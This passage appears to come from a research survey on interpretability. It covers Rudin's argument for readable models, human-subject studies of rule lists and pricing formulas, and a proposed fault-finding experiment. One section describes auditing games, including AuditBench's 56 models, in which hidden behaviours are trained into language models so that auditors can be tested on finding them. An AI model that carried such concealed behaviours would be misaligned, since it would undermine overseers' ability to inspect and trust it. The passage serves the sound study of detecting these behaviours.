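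Oskin and Murty and colleagues both tested their models on BLiMP. Oskin's models had channels for plurals and feed-forward units for negation and comparatives, yet they scored about the same as an ordinary transformer. Murty and colleagues' Pushdown Layers improved syntactic performance without giving individual neurons or values any readable meaning. In these studies, a constraint that matched the structure of sentences helped with grammar more than making single components easier to name.

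## Studies of people reading rules and models

Oskin scored legibility without using readers, and the OpenAI researchers who traced weight-sparse circuits judged the readability of the results themselves. How interpretable a model is depends on what other people can do with it, such as predict its output or find its mistakes. Most experiments on this have used short rule lists or small pricing models, which take a few named quantities as input rather than a sequence of tokens.

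### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that designers should build models people can read instead of adding explanations to unreadable ones. An added explanation is a second model that imitates the original. If it did so perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the reader doesn't know which.

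An explanation can agree closely with a model's predictions without being faithful to how the model makes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a scoring tool that uses only those two could produce the same pattern.

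Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The algorithm that found it minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules).

With *λ* = 0.01, the list includes another rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from one Florida county, the list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake.

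The comparison is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems. Rudin notes that COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, and that its published documentation suggests the model would otherwise be readable. Rudin reports that standard machine learning methods are no more accurate at this task, but extends this finding mainly to structured data with meaningful features. Rudin concedes that readable models can take much more expertise and computation to build.

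The objection about imperfect agreement still applies to recent attempts to extract rules from language models. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from language models trained to classify text. Averaged over six yes-or-no tasks, rules with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the models' decisions. Rules with 16 variables reproduced 88.8%, so even these differed from the model on about one decision in nine. Transformer Programs avoid this problem because their code matches the network exactly.

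### Simulating a model and understanding its parts

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time. Whether a model qualifies can depend on its total size or only on the number of steps needed for one output. In a balanced decision tree with 1,023 questions, a reader answers only ten to reach a decision. Readers of the large frequency ranking programs can't skip steps this way, because the classifier adds up contributions from every variable.

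*The Mythos* argues that rule-based systems are not inherently interpretable, because a long rule list can be decomposable, with an intuitive meaning for every part, without being simulatable. It adds that a compact neural network may be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list.

*Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) gives examples from three methods that add up the effects of many rules. Each rule is readable, but several can apply to the same case and push the prediction in opposite directions, so no single rule gives the model's conclusion. Explaining a decision can be hard even when only one rule applies. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) cites a proof that it is NP-hard to compute one kind of formal explanation for a rule list's decision, a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output. A reader may therefore follow a rule list to its answer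 easily but find it very hard to work out which input values were sufficient for that answer.

Experimenters can test simulatability and decomposability separately. The survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability by asking people for a formula's output, and decomposability by asking how the formula behaves when one variable changes.

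### How the form of a rule set affects readers

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which features of rule sets slow people down. They wrote the rules by hand and set them in two invented domains, recipes and medicines for aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In a typical line, an alien wants dairy or vegetables if it is calm, or if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy.

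Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not pause for too long. Participants answered three kinds of question. In simulation, they chose a recommendation that fitted the rules. In verification, they checked whether a suggested recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact would change the verdict on a recommendation. The table shows the estimated change in response time for correct answers.

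| Change | Recipes | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line (range 2 to 10) | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's output | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more intermediate concept (range 1 to 5) | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts written out in place instead of named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| Each condition appears in one more line | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |
| Counterfactual question instead of simulation (length experiment) | +13.7 s | +21.0 s |

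The effects of concepts were statistically significant in both domains, but the effects of repeated conditions were not significant in either. Lage and colleagues write that the two effects of length were significant only for recipes, but the p-values in their table are much smaller for medicines, so they probably swapped the domains in the text.

The type of question had a significant effect on accuracy, but none of the changes to the rules did. In the length experiment, the odds of a correct answer were about 76% to 82% lower for counterfactual questions than for simulation questions. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants may have taken longer over harder rules instead of making more mistakes. They had also excluded more than half of the recruits, so the results don't show how well an average person copes with such rules.

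The drawback of naming concepts is surprising, because programmers name intermediate results to make code easier to read. In this experiment each named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so naming it saved participants little reading, and they had to look up the definition on another line. Names may be more useful in a long program that uses the same result many times.

### Does a visible model help people catch its mistakes?

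Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four pre-registered experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a model with two features and others saw one with eight, and the model's formula was either visible or hidden. All four versions displayed the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

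The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

People who saw this formula predicted the model's output best, outperforming the other groups by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. These effect sizes, and those in the table below, are independent calculations from the published test statistics and group sizes.

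People were better at simulating the visible two-feature formula, but on typical apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature formula followed theirs. Both groups would have done better to follow the model exactly. People with the visible eight-feature model were the worst at simulating it and at estimating prices.

To test whether people notice mistakes, the experimenters invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which is far too high because the formula does not account for the odd layout. A participant who notices this should choose a much lower price.

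| Experiment | People compared | How much less people corrected the visible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 standard deviations |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 |
| 4. Warning about the unusual layout | 403 | 0.00 (not significant) |

In the first experiment the difference was about $37,000, which is small compared with the model's error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, because the difference disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual layout. It also disappeared in the third experiment, where people gave their own estimates before seeing the model, but that experiment changed other parts of the procedure too.

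However, the experimenters found the faulty case by reading the formula. They saw that it valued bathrooms very highly and designed an apartment to exploit this. The visible formula therefore helped people looking for faults, even though it hindered people pricing one apartment after another. An auditor's work is closer to looking for faults, which the study did not measure.

A person may also predict a model's decisions well without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants studied explanations of an AI's decisions, predicted new decisions and then described the rule in words. With fully correct explanations, 23 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, but only 12 stated the right rule. Nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Judged only by their predictions, all 23 would seem to understand the model.

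### Language models as auditors

Several recent studies use language models in place of human readers. Many are designed as auditing games, in which researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model and measure how much a tool helps an auditor uncover it.

*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with such behaviours and an automated investigator that chooses among auditing tools. Tools that inspect a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used only the model's inputs and outputs. Some tools that worked well on their own did not improve the investigator's results, so the quality of an explanation does not reliably predict how much it will help a reader.

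*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gave agents circuits that researchers had already located in transformers. The stronger agents usually proposed explanations grounded in the evidence. They failed more often at testing these explanations, because they planned incomplete experiments or wrote code that did not run. The study recommends using agents to assist researchers and rejecting any explanation that has not passed a causal test.

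Studies in which people look for faults inside a model are rarer. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) reports six sessions in which computer science graduate students marked the concepts that image classifiers should not have relied on. A brief search of one preprint server in October 2026 found no study in which people or language models audited both an explicit-rule sequence model and a dense-attention one.

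### What carries over to sequence models

The factors that slowed readers in Lage and colleagues' experiment probably also slow readers of Transformer Programs, but by a different amount. At about one second per line, a 2,000-line program would take an extra 35 to 40 minutes to read, but the experiment tested nothing longer than ten lines. Its participants could also scan for the line that matched, whereas a line in a Transformer Program often depends on variables computed much earlier.

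People may predict a model well and still miss its errors. The evidence comes from the first two apartment experiments, the only ones that measured both abilities. They covered a single domain and used participants without special training, and experienced auditors might not be distracted by the same details.

Of Rudin's arguments, the claim that readability need not reduce accuracy applies least well to sequence models. Age and number of prior offences have plain meanings before they enter a model, but the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours, and a RewriteNets rule consists of learned vectors. Kim's grammar performed worse than a tuned transformer at translation, and weight-sparse models need far more computation than dense ones of similar ability. Rudin's argument about unfaithful explanations does not depend on the type of data, so it also applies to attention heatmaps and extracted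 programs.

### A direct comparison

The histogram task from the audit of Transformer Programs would suit a direct comparison because it has only 335,922 possible inputs, few enough for experimenters to know every error in advance. They could train a Transformer Program and an ordinary transformer on the same examples until both were correct on every input. They would then plant the same fault in a copy of each by changing some of the training answers, such as adding one to every count when a sequence begins with two 4s. They could run every input to confirm that both copies had this fault and no other.

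*Pando* (2026) offers a partial template for this design. It trained language models to follow randomly generated decision trees over ten named fields. Agents saw ten random examples and then predicted a model's answers to new inputs, with or without tools for inspecting its internals. The rule was stored in the model's weights, so agents could not read it in the prompt.

In the missing experiment, chance would assign each reader to one of three groups:

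- Readers in the first group receive the Python code of the Transformer Program.
- Readers in the second receive the ordinary transformer's weights and attention patterns, with standard tools for inspecting them.
- Readers in the third receive no internal information about either model.

Every group could run the same number of inputs through the model. The third group is needed because testing alone may find the fault. Random tests easily miss rare faults, as in the histogram audit, so the planted faults should range from common to very rare. Some models should have no faults, so that readers lose points for reporting faults that don't exist.

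The main scores would be the share of faults found and the time taken to find them. Readers would also predict the model's output on new inputs, half of which trigger the fault. They would then describe the fault in words, because people can predict well from a wrong rule. If the true difference between two groups were 0.35 standard deviations, similar to the larger effects in the apartment experiments, each group would need about 130 readers for an 80% chance of detecting it. It could be hard to find that many people who can read both Python and attention matrices. Using language-model agents would be easier, but their results might not hold for people.

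Training may lead the two networks to different algorithms, so they could still differ in more than readability. Another group could examine the Transformer Program's matrices without the code. Any difference between this group's results and those of the people reading the code would come from the presentation alone, because the matrices and the code describe the same function.

Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from auditing games can depend on how researchers implanted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether they transfer to behaviours that arise naturally. The experiment should therefore include some natural faults, such as the original histogram program's inability to answer seven.
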